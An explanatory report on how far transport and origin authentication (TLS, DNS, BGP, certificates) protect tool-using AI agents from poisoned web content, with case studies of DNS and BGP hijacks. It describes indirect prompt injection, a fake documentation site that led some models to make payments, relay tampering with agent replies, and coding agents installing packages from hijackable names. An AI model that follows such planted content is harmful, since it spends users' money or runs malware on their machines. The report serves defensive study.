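# Whether transport and origin authentication can protect tool-using AI agents from poisoned content

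## What happens when an agent fetches a page, and where can the content be altered?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user by calling software tools, such as a web fetcher, a command line or a payment function. Much of what it acts on comes from outside sources, including web pages, files, emails and the output of other programs. Poisoned content is outside material that someone has written or altered to mislead an agent or steer its actions.

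The internet has several protections against forged and altered data. TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, encrypts a connection and authenticates the server at the other end. Other systems sign the answers that turn domain names into network addresses, check the routes that traffic takes, or attach a signature to a file so that anyone can verify it later. Engineers designed most of these for browsers and software downloads. How well they protect an agent depends on where the content was poisoned, and a web page passes through many systems before a language model reads it.

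### Agents and indirect prompt injection

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) describes the loop that an agent runs. A program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. The program executes the call and returns the output to the model, which then picks its next call. The model only produces text and has no direct access to the network or the disk. A coding agent's tools run on the developer's machine, so its tool calls run with the developer's permissions.

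Outside text can influence an agent when a tool returns its output to the model. The model's context then holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched page as one continuous text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions in that text. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model may comply.

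Databases had a similar-looking weakness, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately. David C doubts that language models can be fixed the same way. Training a model to prefer its instructions, or marking outside text as data, can make attacks less likely to succeed, but both methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't make.

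In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) coined the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that an attacker places in material an agent reads, and that the agent follows as if its user had given them. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker needs no access to the model, only the ability to put text where the model is likely to retrieve it, and they demonstrated this against Bing's chatbot.

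A page that states a false fact in an ordinary tone can do as much damage as one containing planted commands, if the agent acts on the fact. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the most effective real attacks as closer to social engineering, or manipulating people, than to crude orders to ignore previous instructions.

### One page, from address to context

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to add an open-source library to a project. The agent finds the library's documentation page, reads the installation instructions and runs the command listed there.

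The agent first has to choose an address. The address may come from the user, from the model's memory of its training data, from a link in another file, or from a search engine. Anyone who can influence one of these sources can send the agent to the wrong site before it requests the page, and every later check will then authenticate the wrong site. This has happened with a page very similar to the one in the example. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, documents a site that posed as the documentation of a Python library. Its makers had raised its ranking in search results, and its text presented a small payment as a routine step in getting the library to work. Zscaler ran its own test agent against the site in a sandbox with 26 different models, and four of them made the payment. The agent had no spending limit, so the result shows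 what a model will do when no external safeguard intervenes.

Once the agent has a web address, its machine uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to translate the domain name into the numerical address of a server. The machine queries a resolver, which is run by an internet provider, an employer or a public service. The resolver queries the servers that hold the domain's official records, then stores the answer for a while so it can reuse it. A dishonest operator can make the resolver return a false answer. An outsider can also get the resolver to accept a forged reply, which then reaches everyone who relies on that resolver until the reply expires. Worse, an intruder who steals the domain owner's login at the company that manages the domain can change the official records themselves. Each of these attacks is a DNS hijack, an unauthorised change to the answers that link a domain name to its servers.

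The agent's packets must then be routed to that IP address. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and each uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to. By default, the neighbours accept these announcements without verifying them and pass them on. A network can therefore draw some or all of another network's traffic to itself by announcing that network's block, or a smaller slice of it, since routers prefer the more specific announcement. This is called a BGP hijack, and it can happen by mistake. In February 2008, an attempt to block YouTube inside Pakistan leaked into the global routing tables and made the site unreachable far beyond the country. Even when every route is correct, the networks along the way could rewrite any packets that travel unencrypted.

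TLS is meant to make both kinds of diversion harmless. The server must present a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that the agent's software trusts to vouch that a particular cryptographic key belongs to the domain name. An impostor who has diverted the traffic but holds no valid certificate for the name cannot complete the connection, and a network in the middle cannot change the page without the agent's software detecting it. However, authorities commonly issue a certificate to anyone who can show control of the domain at that moment, and someone who has just hijacked the domain's traffic may be able to do so.

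The server decrypts the request and sends back the page. A much larger group of people can change what the agent reads here, including the library's maintainers, the hosting company's staff, an intruder, and anyone the site allows to post. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, sorted the injections they found in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by who had placed them. Site operators accounted for 80.6%, other parties whose content the site hosted (such as job postings) for 17.6%, and user comments for 1.8%. These shares count every instance, and an operator can repeat one line across thousands of pages. The gap is smaller when counted by site, with operators responsible on 179 sites and commenters on 81. People in all three groups used access that the site had given them.

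The page may reach the agent through a relay, an intermediary that ends one encrypted connection, sees the plaintext and opens another connection onward. TLS can work correctly on both connections even if the relay alters the content. Examples include a company gateway that inspects employees' web traffic and a hosted service that fetches pages on an agent's behalf. Many agents also reach their model's provider through a router, a relay that offers several providers behind one endpoint and handles the billing. Xie and colleagues explain that such a router holds prompts, tool outputs and the model's replies in plaintext, and that the agent cannot tell whether it received the provider's exact response or a substitute. Even if the documentation page arrives intact and the model names the right package, the router could swap in a different one before the command reaches the developer's machine.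 Zhang (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, tested tampering from this position on two agent benchmarks with five leading models. Rewriting a single field of the reply redirected the agent while the user's own task still finished, which leaves the user little reason to suspect anything.

Finally, the fetching tool reduces the page to text and may shorten it, and the program adds the result to the model's context. A faulty or malicious tool could alter the content here too. The more important change is that the model now reads the text alongside the developer's request and may act on it.

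In the example, the agent acts on the page by running the installation command, which starts a second download, of the package itself, with its own address, lookup, route and server. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, studied this step in coding agents that developers use. The connection to the package registry is authenticated, and a developer can specify the file's exact fingerprint in advance, but no one in the chain compares the package's name, source and version with what the developer meant to install. The agents reliably caught crude misspellings of package names but missed untrusted sources almost everywhere.

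### Two kinds of poisoning

These points of entry fall into two kinds. Tampering in transit means changing or replacing content between its real source and the agent, including by impersonating the source. Examples are a forged DNS answer, a false route and a malicious relay. Authenticated malicious content is harmful content that comes from the source the agent connected to and passes every check of identity and integrity (integrity means that the content has not changed since its source sent or signed it). The fake documentation site that Zscaler found is an example, because the agent requested that site and received its content unaltered.

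The following four cases are borderline. In each, the agent's software detects a valid certificate and an intact connection, so passing these checks doesn't determine how to classify the case.

If an attacker hijacks a domain and uses the hijack to obtain a valid certificate for it, authentication will wrongly accept the attacker's page as coming from the domain's rightful holder. This is still tampering in transit, because the rightful holder never sent the page. Better authentication could in principle prevent it.

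Better DNS, routing or certificates would not protect an agent from a page altered on a hacked server. The owner is a victim too and did not write the harmful text, but the right machine sent the page using the right key. A signature might help if the maintainers had signed the page on another computer and the intruder never got the signing key.

A malicious comment on a reputable site is also authenticated, because the certificate covers the whole domain and doesn't identify who wrote each part of a page. OpenAI mentions that early attacks could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to address visiting agents.

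The expired domain is perhaps the least intuitive of these cases. Suppose a library's maintainers let their domain name lapse and a stranger registers it. The stranger is now the legitimate owner and gets a valid certificate, so a poisoned page he serves from the domain passes origin authentication. Old links, and possibly the model's training data, still identify the domain as the maintainers' site.

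### Four questions about a piece of content

Asking whether content is "trusted" can mean asking at least four separate questions: whether anyone altered the content, who sent it, whether the user wanted the sender's instructions, and whether the content is true and harmless.

Cryptography can reliably detect whether content was altered between two points. In TLS, these are the two ends of one connection, so a relay splits the path into two connections that are protected separately. For signed content, the check covers everything between signing and verification, however many machines handle the file along the way.

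Authentication can also identify who sent something, though strictly it identifies only a key. Linking that key to a domain name depends on a certificate authority having correctly checked who controls the domain, and linking the domain name to "the people who maintain this library" depends on knowledge that no certificate contains.

Authenticating a party does not establish that the user wanted its instructions. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a proposed defence for agents, separates integrity from authorization with the example of a cryptographically signed advertisement, which has perfect integrity even though the user never asked for it. Cryptography can still help once the user has said whose instructions to follow. If the user says to do what Alice's email asks, a verified sender address lets software distinguish Alice's message from one sent falsely in her name. The user's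 permission is also limited in scope, so a developer who wants installation instructions from a library's maintainers has not agreed to let them spend his money.

Cryptography cannot establish whether content is true and harmless. Software that tries to judge this by reading the content faces a task that OpenAI equates with detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Content can also be dangerous when nobody has lied. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports on researchers who examined 8,265 documentation files that companies publish on their own sites for AI agents to read. On 120 sites, the files pointed to software packages or domain names that no one had registered, for reasons such as a copying error or a renamed project. A stranger could register any of those names and put malware behind it without changing the documentation.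 The researchers registered some of them and placed packages there that only reported back when a machine installed them. The first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived in under an hour. According to Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, the researchers knew that agents were involved because the packages also recorded which programs had launched each installation, and these included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

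## What does a TLS connection prove about the content it carries?

When the coding agent requests the library's documentation page, its machine and the web server first exchange a few messages called the handshake. These give the two machines shared secret keys and tie the server's end of the connection to a domain name. The page then travels in encrypted pieces called records. The current version of TLS, 1.3, dates from 2018.

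### The handshake

The handshake begins with a key exchange, which lets two machines agree on a secret while others watch the traffic. Both start from the same public point *G* on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added by a fixed rule. The agent's machine picks a secret number *a* and sends *aG*, which is *G* added to itself *a* times. The server picks *b* and sends *bG*. Each side multiplies what it received by its own number, and both arrive at *abG*. An eavesdropper sees only *aG* and *bG*, and finding *a* or *b* from them should be infeasible.

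The key exchange alone doesn't establish who is at the other end. Someone in the middle could run one exchange with the agent's machine and another with the server, and read everything. The server therefore sends its certificate, which contains a domain name and a public key. Anyone can copy a certificate, so the server also sends a signature made with the matching private key. The signature covers a fingerprint of all the handshake messages so far, including *aG*, *bG* and fresh random values. If an interceptor swaps in their own *bG*, the fingerprint changes and the signature check fails. Replaying a signature from an earlier connection fails too, because the random values differ.

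To decide whether to accept the certificate, the agent's software then follows a chain of signatures, which Hurst (2026) describes in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*. A certificate authority (CA) signs the site's certificate with the key of an intermediate certificate, which is itself signed with the key of a root certificate that ships with the browser. The software checks each signature until it reaches a root on its own list. Chrome's list covers 43 CA owners. In general, any of them can issue a certificate for any domain, so a site's security depends partly on companies its owner has never dealt with.

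The last check compares the name the agent requested with the names in the certificate. Without it, an attacker could present a valid certificate for his own domain.

### One changed byte

The server cuts the page into records of at most 16,384 bytes and encrypts each one. It also attaches a tag, usually 16 bytes long, which it computes from the encrypted data, the secret key and the record's place in the sequence.

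Someone who controls a router on the path could try to change one letter of the package name in the installation command. Encryption alone might not stop him, because with the usual TLS 1.3 ciphers each encrypted byte corresponds to one byte of the page, so changing one changes the matching letter. But the agent's machine also checks the tag, finds that it doesn't match, discards the record and ends the connection with an error. The attacker can't compute a correct tag without the key, and a random guess at a 16-byte tag succeeds about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. Repeating or reordering records also fails, because each tag depends on the record's position.

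An attacker on the network can still block the page or cut it short. The records that arrived before the cut will have passed their integrity checks, so a careless fetching tool might treat a partial page as complete. The tool can detect the cut by checking whether TLS's closing message arrived.

### How a CA checks who controls a domain

All of this relies on the CA tying the key to the right party. Google describes the usual check, in which the CA gives the applicant a random value to put in a particular place, such as a text record in the domain's DNS, then looks for it there. The other common place is a file on the domain's web server. Only someone who controls the domain's DNS records or its server should be able to put the value in either place.

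But the CA has to look for the value over the same internet that the certificate is meant to make safe. Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues point out in *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web’s security to steal $2 million* that CAs often do this over plain HTTP, since the site may not have a certificate yet. An attacker who diverts the CA's traffic to their own machine can answer the check and receive a genuine certificate, as happened in the theft they analyse. CAs now repeat the check from several places on the network, which makes this attack harder.

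Some older checks used email, phone calls or postal mail, often with contact details from public registration records. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers set the rules for certificates, is phasing out 11 of these methods by March 2028. That removes some ways to fool a CA, but the remaining methods still depend largely on DNS and routing.

### The guarantee and its limits

If every check passes, the agent's machine has verified that the bytes came unaltered from a party holding a private key that some trusted certificate authority tied to the requested name.

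That party is often a hosting company or content delivery network, which holds the key and answers visitors for the organisation whose name is on the site. In that case, TLS protection starts at the company's server and gives no evidence of how the page got there. It ends when the agent's machine, or a relay acting for it, decrypts the page.

The TLS guarantee would hold for the hacked server, the malicious comment and the fake documentation site described earlier, because it doesn't cover who wrote the page or whether the agent asked for the right domain name.

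TLS has two other limits that get less attention. A server can send different pages to different visitors, so a developer who opens the same address in a browser may not see what the agent read. TLS also gives the agent no way to prove to a third party what the server sent. Both ends hold the same record keys, so the agent's machine could have produced any of the saved records itself. The model receives the page as plain text with no cryptographic evidence attached.

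### Revocation

A certificate that a CA issued to the wrong person passes all these checks, and so does one whose private key has leaked. The CA can revoke such a certificate by publishing its serial number, but this protects only software that receives the revocation notice. If the software queries the CA during each connection, an attacker who already controls the network path can block the query, and browsers that made these queries have generally accepted the certificate when they got no response.

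Chrome doesn't check with CAs by default to see whether a certificate has been revoked. Google compiles CRLSets, which are compact lists of blocked certificates and keys, and sends them to browsers in the background. CRLSets are mainly for emergencies and contain only some of the certificates that CAs have revoked. Mozilla's CRLite, used in Firefox, aims to include all revoked certificates.

One such emergency occurred in October 2026, when a researcher reported that the private keys of eight intermediate certificates of the Indian CA eMudhra had been generated with too little randomness. According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), anyone could have forged certificates for any website. To use a forged certificate, an attacker would also have had to intercept the connection between the visitor and the site, as Mozilla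 noted in EconoTimes' *Chrome and Firefox Block eMudhra Certificates After Key Flaw* (2026). A DNS or BGP hijack is one way to do that.

Google blocked the keys through a CRLSet, which covered every certificate that shared them and required no browser update. According to Jackson (2026), in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, Chrome and Firefox had blocks in place on 17 October, the day of the report, Apple devices on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. Google later announced, in the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, that Chrome would reject new certificates under eMudhra's one remaining root because eMudhra had not convincingly shown that its other keys were safe.

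Browsers were easier to protect than many other programs, which Jackson warns ignore revocation data and stay exposed until someone updates them. On a Mac, the operating system blocked the bad certificates, but the built-in copy of curl, a command-line download tool, used a separate list of trusted root certificates and didn't check revocation. The Go language and Python's certifi package had fixes within days, while Jackson's list still marked the Node.js fix as pending. The tools that agents use to fetch content often run on software like this.

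### Certificate lifetimes

Revocation works only after someone has noticed the problem, but software that checks certificates properly rejects an expired certificate regardless. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum adopted a schedule that shortens the maximum certificate lifetime in steps and limits how long a CA may rely on an earlier domain check when it issues further certificates.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Maximum reuse of a domain check | Longest total exposure |
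|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

The last column adds the other two. For example, if a CA wrongly accepted someone's proof of control in April 2026, the rules let it reuse that proof to issue another certificate up to 200 days later, and that certificate could last another 200 days. These are upper limits, and many CAs are stricter. Let's Encrypt, the largest CA on the web, has long issued 90-day certificates and also offers some that last about six days.

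Shorter certificate lifetimes help most against a stolen key whose theft nobody has noticed, or a former owner who still holds a valid certificate for a domain he has sold. They do little against a quick attack, because someone who hijacks a domain in the morning can obtain a certificate and use it that afternoon, long before even a 47-day certificate expires.

Short lifetimes also make it easier to retire a weak algorithm, which browser makers must now do quickly. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies said these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" and did not name any algorithm. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the algorithms that the National Security Agency wants operators to look for with those it still accepts.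 He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of TLS uses for key exchange and signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought.

A day later, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome will stop trusting CA keys on P-256, one of those curves, on 15 March 2027. Martin (2026) observed in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that Google gave no reason for singling out P-256. According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*, AI labs had confirmed encryption flaws by 5 December and were working with the US government on them.

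If Valsorda is right, CA keys are the most serious concern for poisoned content. An attacker who broke a key exchange could alter a page only if he broke it while the connection was still open. A CA key stays in use for years, and anyone who computed the private key could sign a certificate for any name, as with eMudhra. Hurst found that about 23% of unexpired certificates were under a CA with a P-256 key. Nearly all of them will expire before Chrome's deadline, so most sites will get a replacement at an ordinary renewal. But moving the sites to new certificates isn't enough, because Valsorda notes that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable roots remain, and Chrome's rule doesn't protect other programs that still accept the old CAs.

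### How much of the web uses HTTPS

Pages sent over plain HTTP get none of this protection, but they are now rare. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS grew from roughly 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off. Much of the remainder is traffic to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, for which a trusted certificate is hard to get. For public sites alone, the HTTPS share in October 2025 was nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac.

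Google planned to deal with the rest in October 2026, by having Chrome 154 ask permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. Chrome 154 shipped slightly early, on 22 September, with the warning on by default (窓の杜, *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に*, 2026). *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on 21 October that the warning now covers all users. Users can click through it or turn it off, and Chrome doesn't repeat it for insecure sites they visit regularly. In an earlier trial, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

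The few remaining HTTP requests pose a disproportionate risk. Thompson and colleagues explain that many are old links that immediately redirect to an HTTPS site, so the visitor never notices the unprotected step. An attacker on the network path can replace that redirect with one to their own site. If that site has a valid certificate for its own name, the resulting connection will pass every TLS check.

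## What do the recorded DNS and BGP hijacks show?

Hijackers who divert traffic from a site that uses TLS still have to get past the certificate check. In 2014, attackers hijacked connections that did not use TLS, between Bitcoin miners (computers that earn bitcoin by processing transactions) and the pools that coordinate them. Madory (2023) reports in *A Brief History of the Internet’s Biggest BGP Incidents* that the attackers collected bitcoin that should have gone to the pools. Later targets did use TLS, and their attackers dealt with it in different ways.

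### MyEtherWallet: visitors clicked past a warning

MyEtherWallet is a website for managing holdings of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. On 24 April 2018, someone diverted traffic meant for the Amazon DNS servers that held the site's official records. The false routes appeared at 11:05 UTC through eNet, a provider in Columbus, Ohio. *What Happened?* (Siddiqui, 2018) reports that monitoring systems showed the routes disappearing from about 12:55, so the hijack lasted almost two hours.

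Only part of the internet accepted the false routes. Siddiqui reports that the monitoring company Dyn saw them at 15% of its measuring points, and he credits several large networks with filtering them out. But the attack reached further through DNS. The impostor DNS server answered queries for myetherwallet.com with the address of a machine at a Russian provider. Any resolver that had accepted the false route stored that answer and passed it on to its users. According to Cloudflare's *BGP leaks and crypto currencies* (2018), this affected the company's public resolver in 11 cities, including Chicago, Sydney and Bangkok. People could therefore land on the fake site even if their own internet provider had rejected the false route.

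Browsers warned visitors about the certificate, which contained the right domain name but was signed by the attackers instead of a certificate authority. Cloudflare explains that the attack could only work on people who continued past the warning. Help Net Security's *MyEtherWallet users robbed after successful DNS hijacking attack* describes the warning as the only sign that something was wrong. Some visitors ignored it, and the attackers took their wallet keys and emptied the wallets.

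Published figures for the loss differ by a factor of about a hundred. According to Madory's history, the attackers amassed $17 million. But Hardeman (2018), writing in the Mozilla mailing list discussion *Regional BGP hijack of Amazon DNS infrastructure*, says the thieves stole about $150,000 in this attack and held an account with more than $17 million in it. Help Net Security also puts the theft at about $150,000, so the lower figure is much better supported.

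It is odd that the attackers didn't get a valid certificate. Wayne Thayer of Mozilla wrote in the same discussion that almost any CA would have given them one, since they controlled the answers a CA would check. Hardeman wondered whether the theft was a distraction and the attackers had used the two hours to get a certificate for another site that used Amazon's DNS. He asked CAs to search their records. A day later there was still no public evidence that any CA had issued such a certificate. Cloudflare's finding that the impostor server answered for only one domain also counts against his theory.

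The bad certificate probably shortened the attack. Bates (2018), posting to the network operators' mailing list NANOG, thought the thieves would have got further if people hadn't complained about the certificate warning. Virus Bulletin's *$150k in cryptocurrency stolen through combined BGP-DNS hijack* (2018) describes an earlier DNS hijack against the security firm Fox-IT, in which the intruders avoided this problem by using their control of DNS to get a valid certificate for the domain.

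An agent's fetching tool usually has no person present to click through a certificate warning. If the tool verifies certificates, as most download software does by default, its connection to a site like this one fails.

### Sea Turtle and DNSpionage: valid certificates and stolen passwords

From about 2017 to 2019, two espionage campaigns changed DNS records at their source. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, discovered one and named it Sea Turtle. CircleID's *State-Sponsored Attack Is Manipulating DNS Systems of National Security Organizations* (2019) reports that it began as early as January 2017, continued into the first quarter of 2019 and hit at least 40 organisations in 13 countries. Most of the targets were in the Middle East and North Africa. The other, DNSpionage, looked similar, but TechRadar's *Sea Turtle hacking group goes after government domains* reports that Talos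 judged with high confidence that Sea Turtle was a separate operation.

In this kind of attack, the intruders break into a domain owner's account at a registrar (a company that sells and manages domain names), into the registrar itself, or into a registry, which runs a whole ending such as .com or .gh. They then point a sensitive name, usually that of a mail or remote-access server, at their own machine, which also lets them pass a CA's domain check. Krebs on Security's *A Deep Dive on the Recent Widespread DNS Hijacking Attacks* (2019) traces one wave of these attacks, by suspected Iranian hackers, to a series of breaches at internet infrastructure companies. Krebs on Security found from records of DNS answers and certificates that the attackers got certificates from Comodo or Let's Encrypt, sometimes within hours of changing the DNS settings and sometimes weeks later.

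People logging in saw a valid certificate and no warning. The more careful attackers secretly relayed the traffic to the real server and copied passwords on the way, because a user who found an empty mailbox might report it. According to Krebs on Security, the attackers took large numbers of email passwords and other sensitive data from governments and companies. Sea Turtle's operators also stole existing certificates from victims' security appliances and used them to capture remote-access passwords (CIO Australia, *Cisco Talos details exceptionally dangerous DNS hijacking attack*).

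One victim was Packet Clearing House (PCH), which provides DNS infrastructure for the top-level domains of more than 130 countries. Bill Woodcock of PCH, quoted on the NANOG mailing list, said that signed DNS records had blocked nearly all of the attack, but that the intruders still got the email credentials of two travelling employees.

The best measurements of these attacks are in *Retroactive Identification of Targeted DNS Infrastructure Hijacking*, by Akiwate, Sommese and colleagues, who looked for unreported hijacks. They started with weekly internet scans from January 2017 to March 2021, covering more than 22 million domains. A hijacker has to put a server online with a certificate for the victim's name, so the researchers searched for servers that appeared briefly on an unfamiliar network in another country, mostly with certificates for names such as "mail" or "vpn". That left 8,143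 suspicious domains. They compared these with logs of DNS answers and issued certificates, then looked for other domains that the same attackers had redirected.

Akiwate and colleagues concluded that attackers had hijacked 41 domains, most of them belonging to governments. In 33 of those cases, the attackers' addresses matched known Sea Turtle addresses. They found a suspicious certificate for 40 of the 41 domains, 28 from Let's Encrypt and 12 from Comodo. The CAs had revoked only four of these certificates. Akiwate and colleagues infer that most victims didn't know about the hijack until after the certificate had expired, if they ever found out.

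The attackers generally redirected a domain for less than a day at a time. For about half of the domains, the DNS logs contain false answers on at most one day. A weekly scan can easily miss hijacks that brief, so the true number may be much higher than 41.

One of the 41 domains belonged to Kyrgyzstan's foreign ministry. Someone changed its DNS records on 20 December 2020, Let's Encrypt issued a certificate for its mail server the next day, and the false answers continued until 12 January 2021. In May 2021 the domain pointed to an attacker's server again, and this time the attacker used a fake site to urge visitors to install a "security update" that was malware. Most of these attackers only wanted passwords, but this one used a trusted domain to deliver harmful content, and someone could poison an agent the same way.

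In another message on the NANOG list, Woodcock argued that Let's Encrypt and Comodo were helping the hijackers by issuing them certificates, so the security practices of both CAs must be inadequate. But the CAs had probably followed their usual procedure, which tests only who controls the domain at that moment. Whether they failed depends on whether a certificate should also mean that the applicant is the domain's rightful owner, as most users probably assume it does.

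The attacks continued after the first public reports. Talos later found new Sea Turtle targets in Greece, Cyprus, Sudan and the United States, according to SecurityWeek. Akiwate and colleagues also list 24 domains that showed signs of preparation for a hijack, but no proof that it went ahead. Of these cases, 21 date from 2020. The researchers could not tell whether the same groups were responsible.

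### KLAYswap: an altered file over a valid connection

The KLAYswap theft is the closest of these cases to an agent's situation. The web page of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, made each visitor's browser load a JavaScript file from developers.kakao.com, which belongs to the technology company Kakao. The exchange used Kakao's service for marketing and customer support (Internet Society, *KlaySwap*, 2022). On 3 February 2022, attackers diverted traffic meant for Kakao's servers and left KLAYswap's own servers alone.

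According to Birge-Lee and colleagues, the false route appeared at 01:04 UTC. The attackers used it to pass a domain check by the certificate authority ZeroSSL, which issued them a valid certificate for developers.kakao.com. They then answered requests for the JavaScript file with their own version, which changed customers' transactions to send the money to the attackers. KLAYswap and Kakao were both using TLS properly, but the attackers' certificate was valid, so it would not trigger a browser warning.

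The false routes appeared intermittently until 04:00 UTC, about three hours in all, while KLAYswap said the attack lasted two hours. Both can be true, since a false route can be in place while no funds are being stolen. KLAYswap put the loss at 2.2 billion won, or about $1.9 million, and began compensating its users. Birge-Lee and colleagues round this to $2 million and estimate that the attackers kept only about half of it, partly because of fees and exchange rates.

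The Korean security firm S2W published the first detailed post-mortem. The false routes were hard to recognise because they named Dreamline, the hosting company that legitimately managed the addresses, as their origin. The Internet Society noticed that they also listed a nonexistent direct link between Dreamline and the carrier Zayo, and concluded that someone on Zayo's network had created the false routes.

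Experts disagree about how much the web's security system is to blame. In a comment under the Princeton post-mortem, Phill Hallam-Baker, who helped design the web's certificate system, blamed the exchange. He argued that nobody should move millions of dollars through a system whose safety depends on a script in the customer's browser. Birge-Lee accepted that the attackers couldn't have used Kakao's server if KLAYswap had loaded no outside scripts, but replied that they could then have hijacked KLAYswap's own domain in the same way. He seems right, although removing an outside script does leave attackers with fewer targets.

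Customers' browsers automatically fetched Kakao's file from an address that a developer had written into the page, found a valid certificate and ran the file. A coding agent that downloads a package does much the same. Checking the certificate correctly would not have protected it in this attack, but comparing the file with a known fingerprint could have. An agent that only reads a page is slightly safer than the browser was, because a browser runs whatever code it receives, whereas a model might not act on altered text.

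### Celer Bridge: a false route with Amazon's name on it

Celer Bridge, a service for converting one cryptocurrency into another, ran partly on Amazon's servers in 2022. On 17 August that year, an attacker diverted traffic for a block of 256 Amazon addresses through a small hosting company, QuickhostUK. It's unclear whether QuickhostUK was a victim too.

According to Madory's *What can be learned from recent BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?*, the false route appeared at 19:39 UTC and quickly spread worldwide. It vanished at 20:22, returned three times and disappeared for good at 22:07. During that period, the attacker impersonated part of Celer's site and gave visitors fraudulent smart contracts (programs that move cryptocurrency automatically) that sent their money to the attacker. The first theft came at 19:51, 12 minutes after the route appeared, and the last at 21:49. The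 attacker took about $235,000.

A BGP announcement lists the networks along a route, and the last one, called the origin, should be the network that the addresses belong to. The attacker listed one of Amazon's network numbers as the origin. Some networks reject routes whose origin isn't authorised for the addresses, but this route passed that check because the Amazon network it listed was authorised.

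Madory points out that the route still looked strange in another way, because every monitoring point showed this block of Amazon's addresses as reachable only through one little-known hosting company. That should have set off an alarm. Amazon announced its own route for the same block at 23:07, an hour after the attack ended. Madory doesn't say what certificate Celer's visitors saw, so it's unclear from his account whether their browsers warned them.

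### Three country registries, September 2026

The most recent case put whole countries' domains at risk. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (6 October 2026) disclosed that attackers had compromised the country endings .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa), changed official DNS records, and obtained certificates for several Google domains and other organisations' domains. The attackers hadn't broken into Google's own systems. Google also said it had no reason to think the CAs had done anything wrong, whereas Woodcock had reached a very different conclusion in 2019.

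Google didn't name the domains, but The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) found them in the certificate transparency logs, the public records of issued certificates. It counted 12 certificates for seven Google and YouTube domains, including google.com.gh and google.as, 11 issued by Let's Encrypt and one by ZeroSSL. They were easy to spot because every other certificate it reviewed for google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as came from Google's own CA. A Let's Encrypt employee confirmed that certificates for Google and YouTube had been issued and revoked. The German newsletter Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* checked the logs itself and reports the same domains and dates.

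CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* takes its count of 32 from the Australian publication iTnews. This doesn't conflict with The Hacker News's count of 12, because The Hacker News searched only for a small set of Google and YouTube names and warned that the total might be higher. iTnews compared the logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates, which also covered other companies' domains. If both counts are right, the other 20 certificates are for names that The Hacker News didn't search for. The count of 12 is better supported, since The Hacker News lists each certificate, while CircleID notes that nobody has independently reproduced the count of 32.

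The attackers targeted one country at a time, and iTnews found that CAs issued most of the certificates for each country within about 90 minutes. Revocation took much longer. The last column below is calculated from the times The Hacker News lists for the 12 certificates.

| Ending and issuer | Certificates | First logged | Revoked | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .gh, Let's Encrypt | 2 | 22 September, 11:03–11:59 | 26 September, 02:41 | About 3 days 15 hours |
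| .sl, ZeroSSL | 1 | 25 September, 04:51 | 26 September, 14:56 | 34 hours |
| .sl, Let's Encrypt | 5 | 25 September, 04:36–06:07 | 1 October, 19:36 | 6 days 13 hours to 6 days 15 hours |
| .as, Let's Encrypt | 4 | 27 September, 03:33–04:37 | 1 October, 19:18 | About 4 days 15 hours |

The median is a little over four and a half days. For google.com.sl, the logs recorded a certificate from each of the two CAs in the same minute. ZeroSSL revoked its certificate after 34 hours, and Let's Encrypt took more than five days longer.

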